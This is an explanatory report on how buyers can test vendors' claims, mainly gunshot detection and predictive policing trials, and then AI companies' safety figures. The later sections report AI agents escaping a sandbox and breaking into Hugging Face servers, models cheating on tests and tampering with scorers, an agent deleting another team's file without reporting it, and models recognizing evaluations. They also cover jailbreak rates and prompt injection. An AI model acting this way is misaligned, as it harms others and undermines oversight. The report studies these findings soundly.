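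A mayor was defending a cancellation with a before-and-after figure, the kind vendors had used for years to sell these products. SoundThinking was mostly right to complain that the figure lacked controls. But according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter*, the company credits ShotSpotter with a 26 percent fall in fatal shootings in Detroit in 2022. That figure has the same problem if it only compares one year with another.

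### What a sound comparison would need

A better study of the shutdown would compare similar places. SoundThinking suggests using high-crime beats in cities that kept ShotSpotter, which is a good idea, although police practices differ between cities. Another option is to compare Chicago beats just inside and just outside the old coverage area. Either way, researchers would need several years of monthly figures from before the shutdown to see whether the two groups' figures usually rose and fell together, including in winter.

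Chicago switched off its whole ShotSpotter system on one night. Officials had installed it in the most violent districts first, but they did not choose the shutdown date because of conditions in any particular beat, which makes the effect of the shutdown easier to isolate. However, any other change in policing that fall could look like an effect of the shutdown. Topper and Ferrazares had less of this problem because districts got ShotSpotter at different times.

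The study would also have to measure both sides of the trade-off between shootings and other emergencies. For other emergencies, the time until a dispatcher finds an available officer is a better measure than arrival time because its records are more complete. For shootings, the most useful outcomes are how long victims waited and whether they survived. Researchers should count victims for whom nobody called 911 separately, though there may be too few of them for a firm answer.

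Vargas told aldermen that SoundThinking owns the sensor data under its old contract, so the city can't independently check the company's claims. He also promised a causal analysis, with data and code, for August 2026, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report*. Publishing the code would at least let SoundThinking and other critics test alternative comparisons.

### Detroit kept its sensors on

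Detroit was also looking for other vendors in 2026 but kept ShotSpotter in the meantime. Police chief Todd Bettison asked for a nine-month, $2.06 million extension so his department could review bids. He said ShotSpotter had been the only technology available when the city started, according to *Detroit may replace its controversial ShotSpotter technology* (2026). SoundThinking, Motorola Solutions and Eagle Protection Agency had submitted proposals. All three members of the council committee handling the request were skeptical, but the full council approved the extension 5 to 4 on June 30, WRGA reports.

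The council had more research to go on than most buyers do, and much of it was discouraging. Bettison pointed to 256 arrests in 2025, another raw count. A short extension is easier to justify than another long contract, since switching off the sensors and reinstalling them later could be expensive. But in its request for bids, Detroit also proposed expanding gunshot detection into two more precincts, so it was planning a larger system before it had established what the existing one achieved.

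Divya Ramjee, co-author of one of the discouraging Detroit studies, told Michigan Public that the study's results could have been more conclusive if the city had released more data on victims' outcomes, ambulance response times and solved cases. Detroit could collect those figures during the nine months it has paid for, whichever company it chooses next.

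## How should a buyer design a field trial of an AI product?

Chicago's plan for a gunshot detection pilot had the right aim. According to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026), the city's chief procurement officer wrote in October 2026 that test runs in six police districts would let officials "independently evaluate vendors' claims" before making long-term investments. But WTTW's account mentions no comparison districts and no result that would lead the city to decide against buying. *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'* (Hecke, 2026) quotes an alderman who said that nobody had consulted the police department, whose officers would have to respond to the alerts. Officials were still revising the plan in November, so they had time to fix these problems.

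### Write down the claim and the alternative

The buyer should start by writing the vendor's claim so that a trial could prove it false. For example, the buyer could replace "improves public safety", which is too vague to test, with "officers will reach people who have been shot at least a minute sooner, without slower responses to other urgent calls". This second claim is about operational effect, so a trial of it needs arrival times more than crime counts, and a good result would not establish that shootings fall.

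The buyer should compare the product with whatever they would otherwise use. For crime forecasts, that is usually a map of last year's hot spots, and for a court risk score it might be a formula using age and prior convictions. Both sides of the trial need the same staffing, because if only the officers with the new map get overtime, the trial mostly measures the effect of overtime.

The buyer should also staff the trial at a level it can sustain, because a pilot that depends on unusual effort tests conditions the buyer won't have later. In Shreveport, analysts made the forecast maps by hand, and RAND judged that the whole effort couldn't be kept up for more than six months.

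### Run it silently first

In a silent run, the product processes live data but nobody acts on its output. This is the cheapest way to measure accuracy, and it has to come first because patrols can change the events that the product predicts.

A silent run also shows how often the product and the comparator disagree. If their maps mark mostly the same boxes, a field trial will not show a difference between them, and the buyer can skip it. In the silent tests of PredPol, Mohler and colleagues found that about 14 percent of the software's and the analyst's boxes overlapped in Kent, and 9 percent in Los Angeles, so a field trial made sense.

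During a field trial of a gunshot detection system, police can fire test shots at known times and places. *Field Evaluation of the ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System* (Mazerolle, Frank and colleagues, 2000) describes a federally funded trial in Redwood City, California, in the 1990s in which researchers did this. The system detected and located at least 80 percent of the test shots.

### Choose what to randomize

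| Unit | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Maps and alerts that staff can switch on and off | Effects carry over into the next period |
| Areas | Fixed equipment and effects that build up slowly | Too few areas, or effects that cross their borders |
| Cases | Risk scores for individual defendants | Staff apply what they learn from one case to the next |

The PredPol trial randomized days, the Shreveport trial randomized districts, and the Dane County trial randomized cases. The unit of randomization should be large enough to contain most of the effect. If an alert on one street takes a patrol car away from the next street, randomizing streets would make the second street look worse and exaggerate the benefit to the first.

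Buyers should assign sites at random only after engineers have checked every site. *A partially randomized field experiment* (Ratcliffe, Lattanzio and colleagues, 2018) describes a Philadelphia trial of gunshot sensors in which the checks came later. The researchers planned to match 40 police camera sites into 20 pairs by gun crime, residents' income and land use, and to pick one site in each pair at random. Engineers then found some of the chosen sites unsuitable, and the city swapped the two sites in five pairs. In two other pairs, a miscommunication led the city to install sensors at both sites. A driver also knocked down one of the poles. The researchers ended up with 17 pairs, only eight of which followed the random assignment.

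### Compare by assignment, and record use

The main analysis should compare the days, areas or cases that the lottery assigned to the product with those it did not, whether or not staff used the product. Comparing by use instead can make an ineffective product look effective, and PredPol's 7.4 percent figure has this weakness. Suppose a forecasting product does nothing, and a district has eight crimes on busy days and four on quiet ones. If officers have time to visit the forecast boxes only on quiet days, the product seems to halve crime when an analyst compares days with visits to days without. If the analyst compares by assignment, both groups average about six crimes.

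Researchers need a record, preferably an automatic one, of when staff use the product. Suppose a trial of crime-forecasting software finds that crime is 2 percent lower on the days assigned to the software, and that officers followed the forecasts on 40 percent of those days and on no others. If the assignment affected crime only through those patrols, crime fell by about 5 percent (2 ÷ 0.4) on the days officers followed the forecasts. The buyer should plan on a 2 percent reduction unless it has a realistic way to get officers to follow the forecasts more often.

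### Fix the outcomes and the analysis

A gunshot detection trial has many outcomes worth measuring. The City of Minneapolis' *Landscape of Municipal Analysis on Gunshot Detection Systems* mentions arrests, evidence, response times, time at the scene, gun violence and whether residents call 911 less. Residents may also want the city to track unjustified arrests, since most respondents in a Chicago poll worried that gunshot detection would lead to more of them, according to WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026).

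The evaluator can report every outcome measured, but should name one or two in advance as the basis for the decision. If a product has no effect and an analyst tests 18 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 percent level, there is a 60 percent chance that at least one will look significant. Publishing the outcomes, the formula for the analysis and the end date before the trial starts prevents anyone from later picking an outcome that looked significant by chance.

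### How large does the trial have to be?

Suppose each area has an average of *a* crimes a month without the product and *b* with it. If crimes occur independently, the variance of a monthly count equals its average. With *n* area-months in each arm of the trial (the one with the product and the one without), the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √((*a* + *b*) ÷ *n*). To be significant at the 5 percent level, a difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 percent chance of that, the true difference has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in all. Since 2.8² is 7.84,

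*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*a* + *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)².

If each area averages 2.0 crimes a month and the buyer hopes for a 10 percent fall, *b* is 1.8 and *n* is 7.84 × 3.8 ÷ 0.04, or about 745 area-months per arm. The buyer could reach that with a year-long trial in 62 areas with the product and 62 without it.

| Fall in crime to detect | Area-months per arm | Crimes expected in the arm without the product |
|---|---|---|
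| 10% | 745 | 1,490 |
| 20% | 176 | 353 |
| 30% | 74 | 148 |
| 50% | 24 | 47 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes a trial roughly four times the size. The number of crimes needed, shown in the last column, doesn't depend on how common crime is. To detect a 10 percent fall, a trial needs about 1,490 crimes in the arm without the product, whether they come from a few violent districts or hundreds of quiet streets.

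Low use of a product increases the sample a trial needs. If forecasts cut crime by 10 percent when officers follow them, but officers follow them on only 40 percent of shifts, the average fall in crime is 4 percent. The trial then needs about 4,800 area-months per arm instead of 745.

Real trials usually need more data than the formula suggests because crimes cluster. One burglar can add ten burglaries to a month. Shreveport had 21 district-months per arm, with roughly 45 property crimes in each district-month. By the formula, that would be enough to detect a fall of about 13 percent. RAND used the actual variation in the counts and put the detectable fall at 30 percent, so the trial needed four or five times as much data as the formula implies.

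Some of the noise in the Shreveport trial was avoidable. RAND compared each month's crimes with those in the same month of the previous year, but the correlation between the two years was 0.26 in one group of districts and about zero in the other. Subtracting such a weakly related figure adds more noise than it removes. A regression that adjusts for past crime only as far as it predicts current crime would not have added this noise.

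### Why tiny forecast areas defeat a trial

Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, applied this kind of calculation to their own predictive policing experiment in Philadelphia. They looked only inside the forecast squares, which were 500 feet on a side. In the districts with marked cars, the squares had a property crime during 1.3 percent of day shifts, compared with 3.3 percent in the control districts. That rate is 60 percent lower, but with five districts and 90 days in each arm, the difference is between 6 shifts with a crime and 15.

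Even if all those shifts were independent, the trial would have needed about 915 per arm by the simple formula, and it had 450. The shifts also came from only ten randomized districts, so any lasting difference between the districts could be mistaken for an effect of the product. Taylor and Ratcliffe put the trial's chance of detecting a 60 percent fall at 14 percent using a standard method and 25 percent using simulation. A 10 percent fall would be a more reasonable hope for most products. Detecting one would take about 45,000 shifts per arm by the simple formula, or 24 years with five districts in each arm.

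Taylor and Ratcliffe then tried several changes to the design. (The title refers to Pope Francis's visit to the city in 2015, which kept the police from running the property crime phase longer.)

| Design | Power by standard method | Power by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As run | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as long | 14% | 24% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts instead of 5 | 24% | 36% |
| 46 districts instead of 10 | 32% | 63% |
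| Forecast areas 15 times as large | 85% | More than 99% |

*All figures assume that the cars reduce the share of shifts with a crime by 60 percent.*

A longer trial barely helps because more days in the same ten districts do not remove the differences between them. Much larger forecast areas help because they contain more crime. But, as Taylor and Ratcliffe acknowledge, the calculation assumes that one car would be as effective over 15 times the ground, and that crime would rise in proportion to the area even though the software had already picked the riskiest squares. In their simulation, a trial with areas that large would usually detect a fall of only 12 percent, so it could still detect an effect if the patrols were somewhat less effective than assumed.

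They did not test randomizing days within each district. Every district would then have days with and without the patrols, so the lasting differences between districts would largely cancel out, and a longer trial would help much more. But deterrence may last into the next day, which would make the two kinds of day look more alike.

### What a null result is worth

A small trial that finds no significant effect should barely change a buyer's mind. Suppose the buyer thinks a product has a 50 percent chance of working. If it works, a trial with 25 percent power will miss the effect 75 percent of the time. If it doesn't work, the trial will find no significant effect 95 percent of the time. After a null result, the chance that the product works is 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.95), or 44 percent. With 80 percent power, it would be 17 percent.

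The range of effects compatible with the data is more useful than the word "significant". In the Philadelphia sensor trial, Ratcliffe and colleagues estimated that confirmed gunfire rose 18 percent because of the sensors, but the data were compatible with effects from a 39 percent decrease to a 129 percent increase. This result does not show that the sensors found no additional gunfire.

Small trials also overestimate the effects they do find. With a quarter of the 745 area-months, a measured fall in crime has to reach 14 percent to be statistically significant. If the true fall is 10 percent, every significant result in the product's favor will overestimate it.

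### A city tests gunshot detection

A hypothetical city with eight patrol districts wants sensors over a 16-square-mile area that has about 325 shootings a year. Policing Insight reports that ShotSpotter costs $65,000 to $90,000 per square mile a year, plus $10,000 per square mile to start, so the first year would cost $1.2 million to $1.6 million. The city wants to know whether alerts get officers to shooting victims at least a minute sooner than 911 calls alone, and whether they delay responses to other urgent calls by half a minute or more.

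During the silent run, the first three months after installation, alerts would go only to an outside evaluator. Search crews would visit a random sample of the alert locations the next morning, police would fire test shots, and the evaluator would check how many known outdoor shootings had set off an alert. The city would stop if precision or the detection rate fell below a minimum it had set in advance.

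For the next 48 weeks, the evaluator would draw lots every four weeks to decide which four districts receive alerts, with each district getting them half the time. The lots would cover whole districts because the same patrol cars answer both alerts and other calls. The sensors would keep recording everywhere, so the evaluator would often know when a shot was fired even if police got no alert.

This gives 48 four-week periods in each arm. For averages such as response times, the formula becomes *n* ≈ 7.84 × 2*s*² ÷ *d*², where *s* is the standard deviation and *d* is the difference to detect. If the average time to find a free officer varies by 0.8 minutes between periods, detecting a half-minute delay takes about 40 periods per arm. If arrival times at shootings vary by three minutes, detecting a one-minute gain takes about 141 shootings per arm, and the city can expect about 150. (The 0.8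 and the three minutes are invented, and a real city would calculate them from its own records.)

The buyer should not judge the product by the number of shootings, because about 150 shootings per arm would at best be enough to detect a 30 percent fall, and clustering would make even that doubtful. The evaluator should still publish the counts so that researchers can combine them with counts from other cities.

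The trial would still be biased if residents call 911 less because they know about the microphones, since the periods without alerts would then look worse than a city with no sensors. To check for this, the evaluator should compare how often people called about known shootings before and after installation.

### Is it ethical to withhold alerts?

A serious objection to this trial is that someone could lie wounded while an alert about the shooting goes only to a researcher's computer. The argument for going ahead is that nobody in the city gets alerts now, and the city doesn't know whether alerts would help shooting victims more than they would harm people with other emergencies.

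The city should also estimate how many people the trial is likely to affect, and publish that estimate before the trial starts. According to *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, people called 911 about 50 of the 52 incidents in which someone was wounded or killed. Withholding half the alerts there for a year would therefore have left at most about one victim for whom police got neither an alert nor a call. Perhaps a dozen others would have waited for police until somebody called.

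The buyer can also reduce the risk of withholding alerts. It should hide withheld alerts from dispatchers so that nobody on duty has to ignore one. It could always send alerts that report many gunshots, although the trial would then not measure their value. An outside panel could review deaths every month and stop the trial if necessary.

In a milder version, police would send officers to every alert but vary the priority. Durham's police gave gunshot notifications the same priority as household alarms, while Chicago's treated them like a gun crime in progress. A city could randomly assign each district to one of these policies. The trial would show whether rushing to every alert is worth the delay to other calls, but not whether the city needs the sensors.

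### If officials refuse to randomize

Officials who won't withhold alerts may still agree to choose the order of installation by lottery. If the vendor can equip only two districts every few months, some have to wait anyway.

If police insist on choosing the rollout order, researchers can compare districts that have the system with synthetic controls, as Connealy and colleagues did for eleven rollout stages in Chicago. This evidence is weaker, but the city can strengthen it by collecting several years of monthly figures and publishing its choice of comparison areas before the first alert. A city with many small areas could instead install sensors wherever past shootings exceed a fixed number, then compare areas just above and just below that cutoff.

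None of these designs will work if the funding ends too soon. St. Louis police won a federal grant in 2021, but staff shortages, a change of plan and new city rules on surveillance delayed the new ShotSpotter sensors until March 2025. The project ended that September. *FY21*, the final evaluation by Mares, Murphy and Maier, had only about six months of data and called the early decline in gun assaults promising but not conclusive. Police had also added license plate readers in the spring and cameras in July, so a longer follow-up might not have isolated the effect of the sensors. An evaluation period should start when the product begins operating rather than when the parties sign the contract.

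### Terms to put in the contract

A buyer has the most leverage before signing, so the contract should cover everything the trial will need:

- The buyer owns the data, including alerts, discarded sounds or unused forecasts, and records of software changes. The evaluator may see sensor locations in confidence.
- The evaluator may publish the results without the vendor's or the police department's approval. The vendor may comment on a draft, and the evaluator publishes those comments too.
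- Neither the vendor nor the department using the product pays the evaluator. The city council, an auditor or an outside grant could.
- The contract states the result needed for renewal, and what happens if the result is unclear.
- The buyer can leave after the trial without a penalty, and the vendor removes its equipment.

Buyers are most likely to overlook planning for an unclear result. Many of the trials of police products had unclear results, and the buyer usually kept using the product. A city could instead agree with the vendor beforehand that the contract ends unless the trial shows a benefit, or that an unclear result extends the trial once at a reduced price.

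### What procurement rules already require

US federal agencies already have to do some of this. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires them to test "high-impact" AI systems before deployment, assess their impact and keep monitoring them, according to the law firm Covington (2025). A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, for example, people's rights or safety.

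The other memo, M-25-22, covers purchases. A legal summary on Mondaq lists terms that contracts should address, including performance validation, testing before the award, rights to government data and outputs, and protection against dependence on one vendor. According to another summary, on JD Supra, whatever the agency needs to operate and monitor the system must remain available for as long as necessary.

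These terms give a buyer much of what it needs for a trial, but an agency could still validate a product's performance without comparing it with anything else. The memos apply to federal agencies, not to city police or county courts. Federal contracts generally let the government end a purchase for its own convenience, though it may owe the vendor some costs. A city can write the same right into its contracts.

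### Are trials too slow for software that changes every month?

The vendor may replace the software several times during a 48-week trial. The result would then be an average over all the versions, and the trial would be too small to show which worked best. That average is still useful for a subscription, because the buyer is paying for the service with its updates. The evaluator should record the dates of major changes. A completely new type of sensor would need a new trial.

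A vendor can test the accuracy of each new version by running it overnight on recordings of sounds whose causes are known and giving its reviewers a blind sample. Field trials take longer because they measure what staff do and how the public responds, but these change less with each update. For example, Shreveport's commanders skipped monthly meetings, and a new version of the model would not have changed that.

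Buying is often slow too. The City of Chicago's *Request for Proposals (RFP) for Gun Violence Detection Technology* (2025) went out on February 3, 2025, with responses due on April 11. The city still had no contract in November 2026, when the council set the 30-day deadline that Lum reported. In that time, the city could have run a three-month silent test several times over. It could still meet the deadline by awarding a contract that begins with a trial.

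The objection about cost is stronger. If the imagined city's evaluation cost $500,000, as the Kansas City and Chicago study did, it would add 11 to 15 percent to the price of a three-year contract. Several cities could share that cost and combine their data, which would also let them detect smaller effects. For a product as cheap as Plainfield's PredPol subscription, at $20,500 for the first year, a full field trial would not be worth the cost. An analyst could instead spend a few days comparing silent forecasts with last year's hot-spot map.

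A buyer that keeps a product can also switch it off for one randomly chosen week in every eight to continue measuring its effect as the product changes. This takes about 2.3 times as long as an even split to reach the same precision, but staff have the product for the other seven weeks.

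## Do these lessons apply to AI companies' safety claims?

Companies that sell general AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish safety figures much as police vendors published accuracy figures. A buyer can ask the same questions about both: what the tester counted, who ran the test, what the result was compared with, and whether the figure describes the model's output, people's work or the resulting harm. But general models differ from gunshot detectors in ways that make some of the methods that worked on police products less effective.

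### What did the tester count?

When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a "system card", a long report on the model's abilities and risks. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its Claude Mythos 5.2 model as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* describes one of the tests behind that rating. Anthropic put the model in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that staff had deliberately weakened. The model used files or login credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

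Anthropic chose the scenarios, ran them and compared the result with those of its other models. The drop from 39 percent to 3.1 percent is useful to a customer upgrading from Mythos 5. But the model could misbehave much more or less often than 3.1 percent of the time in a customer's office, where the tasks are different and nobody has weakened the sandbox on purpose.

The choice of denominator matters as much as it did for ShotSpotter. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Passes that involved cheating made up 15.4 percent of all attempts, or 37.1 percent of all passes. A vendor could honestly report the lower figure and a critic the higher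 one.

The wording of the instructions also changed the result. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden shortcuts and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, a broader measure of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. A tester could therefore cut the average rate by almost three-quarters without changing the models.

### One attempt or fifty?

Claims about resistance to misuse often concern "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured how long its experts needed to find a jailbreak that worked on almost any request. According to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. That is a real gain, measured by an outside tester, but several hours of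 expert work is still not much of an obstacle for a determined group.

According to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4 percent chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can try again. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

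| | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 19% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 59% | 95% |

*The figures for 15 and 50 attempts are calculations from the single-attempt rates.*

Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from failures will do better than the table's figures, and one who keeps repeating a useless trick will do worse. The success rate also depends heavily on whether attempts or attackers are counted. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, participants broke a model's safeguards in 2.8 percent of 5.7 million attempts, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26 percent, succeeded at least once. For a buyer worried about misuse, the share of attackers who eventually succeed is usually more relevant. Neither figure measures how many people could go on to build a weapon, which would also take materials and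 skill.

### Is it suitable for children?

Claims about children tend to be vaguer. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". That phrase describes product features, but it doesn't include a count or name the competitors OpenAI has in mind.

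A testable safety claim would give the share of 13-year-olds the software recognizes as minors, the share of adults it wrongly restricts, and how often it refers teenagers to help when they mention suicide. An outside tester could check the last figure with scripted conversations. Good results would still show only how the software behaves. To find out whether fewer children come to harm, researchers would have to follow children who use the product and similar children who don't.

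### Testers who need the company's permission

Anyone with a paid account can test how a released model answers. Outsiders who want to examine an unreleased model, or the logs of what a company's own AI agents did, need the company to let them in. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using software tools.)

The investigation of a break-in in the summer of 2026 is one example of such access. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of their report. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's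 offices over a total of six days. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary with the same title that OpenAI set the period to be investigated, July 7 to 13.

The investigators got much more evidence than most auditors of police products did. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Edgeworth's auditors, by comparison, never listened to a ShotSpotter recording. But the investigation did not cover earlier episodes during training, and OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

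That statement makes the report more trustworthy, but the investigators still depended on OpenAI for data and, to some extent, for permission to publish. They could also vouch only for the period they examined. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited time and whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests.

### The October dismissals

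In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers give different reasons. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not describe the violations. The company called its investigation "thorough", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

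The researchers say OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

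Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while talking to an approved tester. But the firings could make outside testing harder even if OpenAI's account is correct. Investigators with six days on site need employees to tell them which records exist and what they mean. Employees who believe a colleague lost his job over contact with METR may say less. The three researchers raised a similar fear in their letter and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company. A published rule on what employees may tell testers would protect both sides.

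OpenAI describes its use of outside testers more favorably. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, it says that it has supported independent evaluations before release since GPT-4 and that outside teams apply their own methods. Both accounts can be true, since a company may give generous access before a launch and less after an embarrassing incident. Aswad (2026) raises similar doubts about Anthropic in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asking whether the company's approach to outside evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

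Some testers also have financial ties to the companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the nonprofit evaluator received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money was donated without conditions, and the companies themselves gave nothing. ShotSpotter's and PredPol's evaluators rarely disclosed their funding this precisely. Readers can use the disclosure to decide whether to discount Transluce's findings.

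### The same test on rival products

Buyers of police software seldom had an outside test that compared competing products. Gray Swan provides one for AI agents, a tracker that measures how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the system that scores their work. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, but 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

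*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. With only 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4 percent. Repeating a scenario doesn't help much, because it provides no information about other kinds of task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The test can therefore separate the best models from the worst, but not reliably rank models a few points apart.

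The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A buyer whose agents read email from strangers might reasonably prefer a model that ranked lower on the cheating test.

Gray Swan has a financial tie to AI developers because it sells them private evaluations, though it says it pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. Its co-founder Zico Kolter has a more direct tie to OpenAI. In September 2026 he was leading the OpenAI board committee that has the final say on releasing new models, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). OpenAI's models then took the top four places on Gray Swan's cheating test. Nothing suggests that Gray Swan favored them, and it publishes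 results for every model and environment. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which is sensible but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the items suit some models better than others.

Results from another tester would help check Gray Swan's. In July, AISI reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least sometimes on its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's model did worse, but these were older models on different tasks, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts Gray Swan's. AISI reviews runs by hand and treats its counts as lower bounds. Its use of "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

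### Trials with programmers and students

Randomized field trials work for general AI products when the outcome is common. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. METR randomly assigned whether the programmer could use AI on each of 246 real tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. Their mistake shows the risk of relying on the opinions of satisfied customers, as many police chiefs did when choosing software.

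The result soon went out of date. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reported that programmers from the first study now took about 18 percent less time with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR considered this estimate unreliable because many programmers were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which removed the tasks where AI probably helped most. Police officers never depended on PredPol in this way. Once people can't imagine working without a product, a comparison group is very hard to find, which is a good reason to run the trial early.

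Three trials of AI tutors in 2026 gave very different answers:

| Trial | Who reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone, eight weeks, led by teachers | Google DeepMind | Math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Oreopoulos and Low | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
| A tutor built into courses at a US university, with 30 instructors | Liu and colleagues | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

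*The sources are Google DeepMind's* Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone, *Oreopoulos and Low's* One Click Away *and Liu and colleagues'* The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring, *all from 2026.*

The best result came from the tutor's maker, but that may not fully explain the difference, because the students, subjects and ways of using the tutor also differed. In Sierra Leone teachers led the sessions, while in Tennessee students seldom used the tutor, much as Plainfield's officers seldom used their forecasts. None of the three results necessarily applies to another school's pupils. But the university trial shows that an ordinary field trial can detect harm from an AI product when the harm is as common as a lower grade.

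### A test that the product can recognize

Some AI models can often tell when they are being tested, whereas a microphone can't distinguish a test shot from a real one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes AISI's results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model recognized 80 percent of the evaluations as tests, up from 72 percent for the previous version, but it mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. A tester who looked only for such remarks would have concluded that the model rarely noticed it was being tested.

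The problem seems to have grown since then. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. These figures make it harder to assume that the good results will carry over to ordinary use. They don't show that the results are false, because a model may notice a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway.

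Carmakers have exploited the same gap. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and made the engine run cleaner during it, and researchers noticed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to check logs of what models do in real work. The Volkswagen case is a good argument for such field evidence, but the logs belong to the AI companies and their customers, so testers again need permission.

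Frequent releases also make these lessons harder to apply to AI models. Gray Swan lists five new models from OpenAI and Google between November 10 and 18, 2026. Two of Google's came out six days apart and had cheating rates of 18.6 and 8.0 percent, so a result for one would be a poor guide to the other. A city can average over a gunshot detector's updates during a year-long trial, but this makes less sense for AI models whose behavior differs this much. Customers may also have moved to another model before the trial ends. Developers and outside testers can rerun automated tests on every release, but a trial of how teachers or nurses use the product can't restart every few weeks.

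### No failures in 1,000 trials

The worst harms that people fear from AI, such as help with a biological weapon or the loss of human control over powerful systems, would be rare. If a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failure, the true failure rate can still be above zero. The highest rate *p* that would leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

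Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent.

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
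| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
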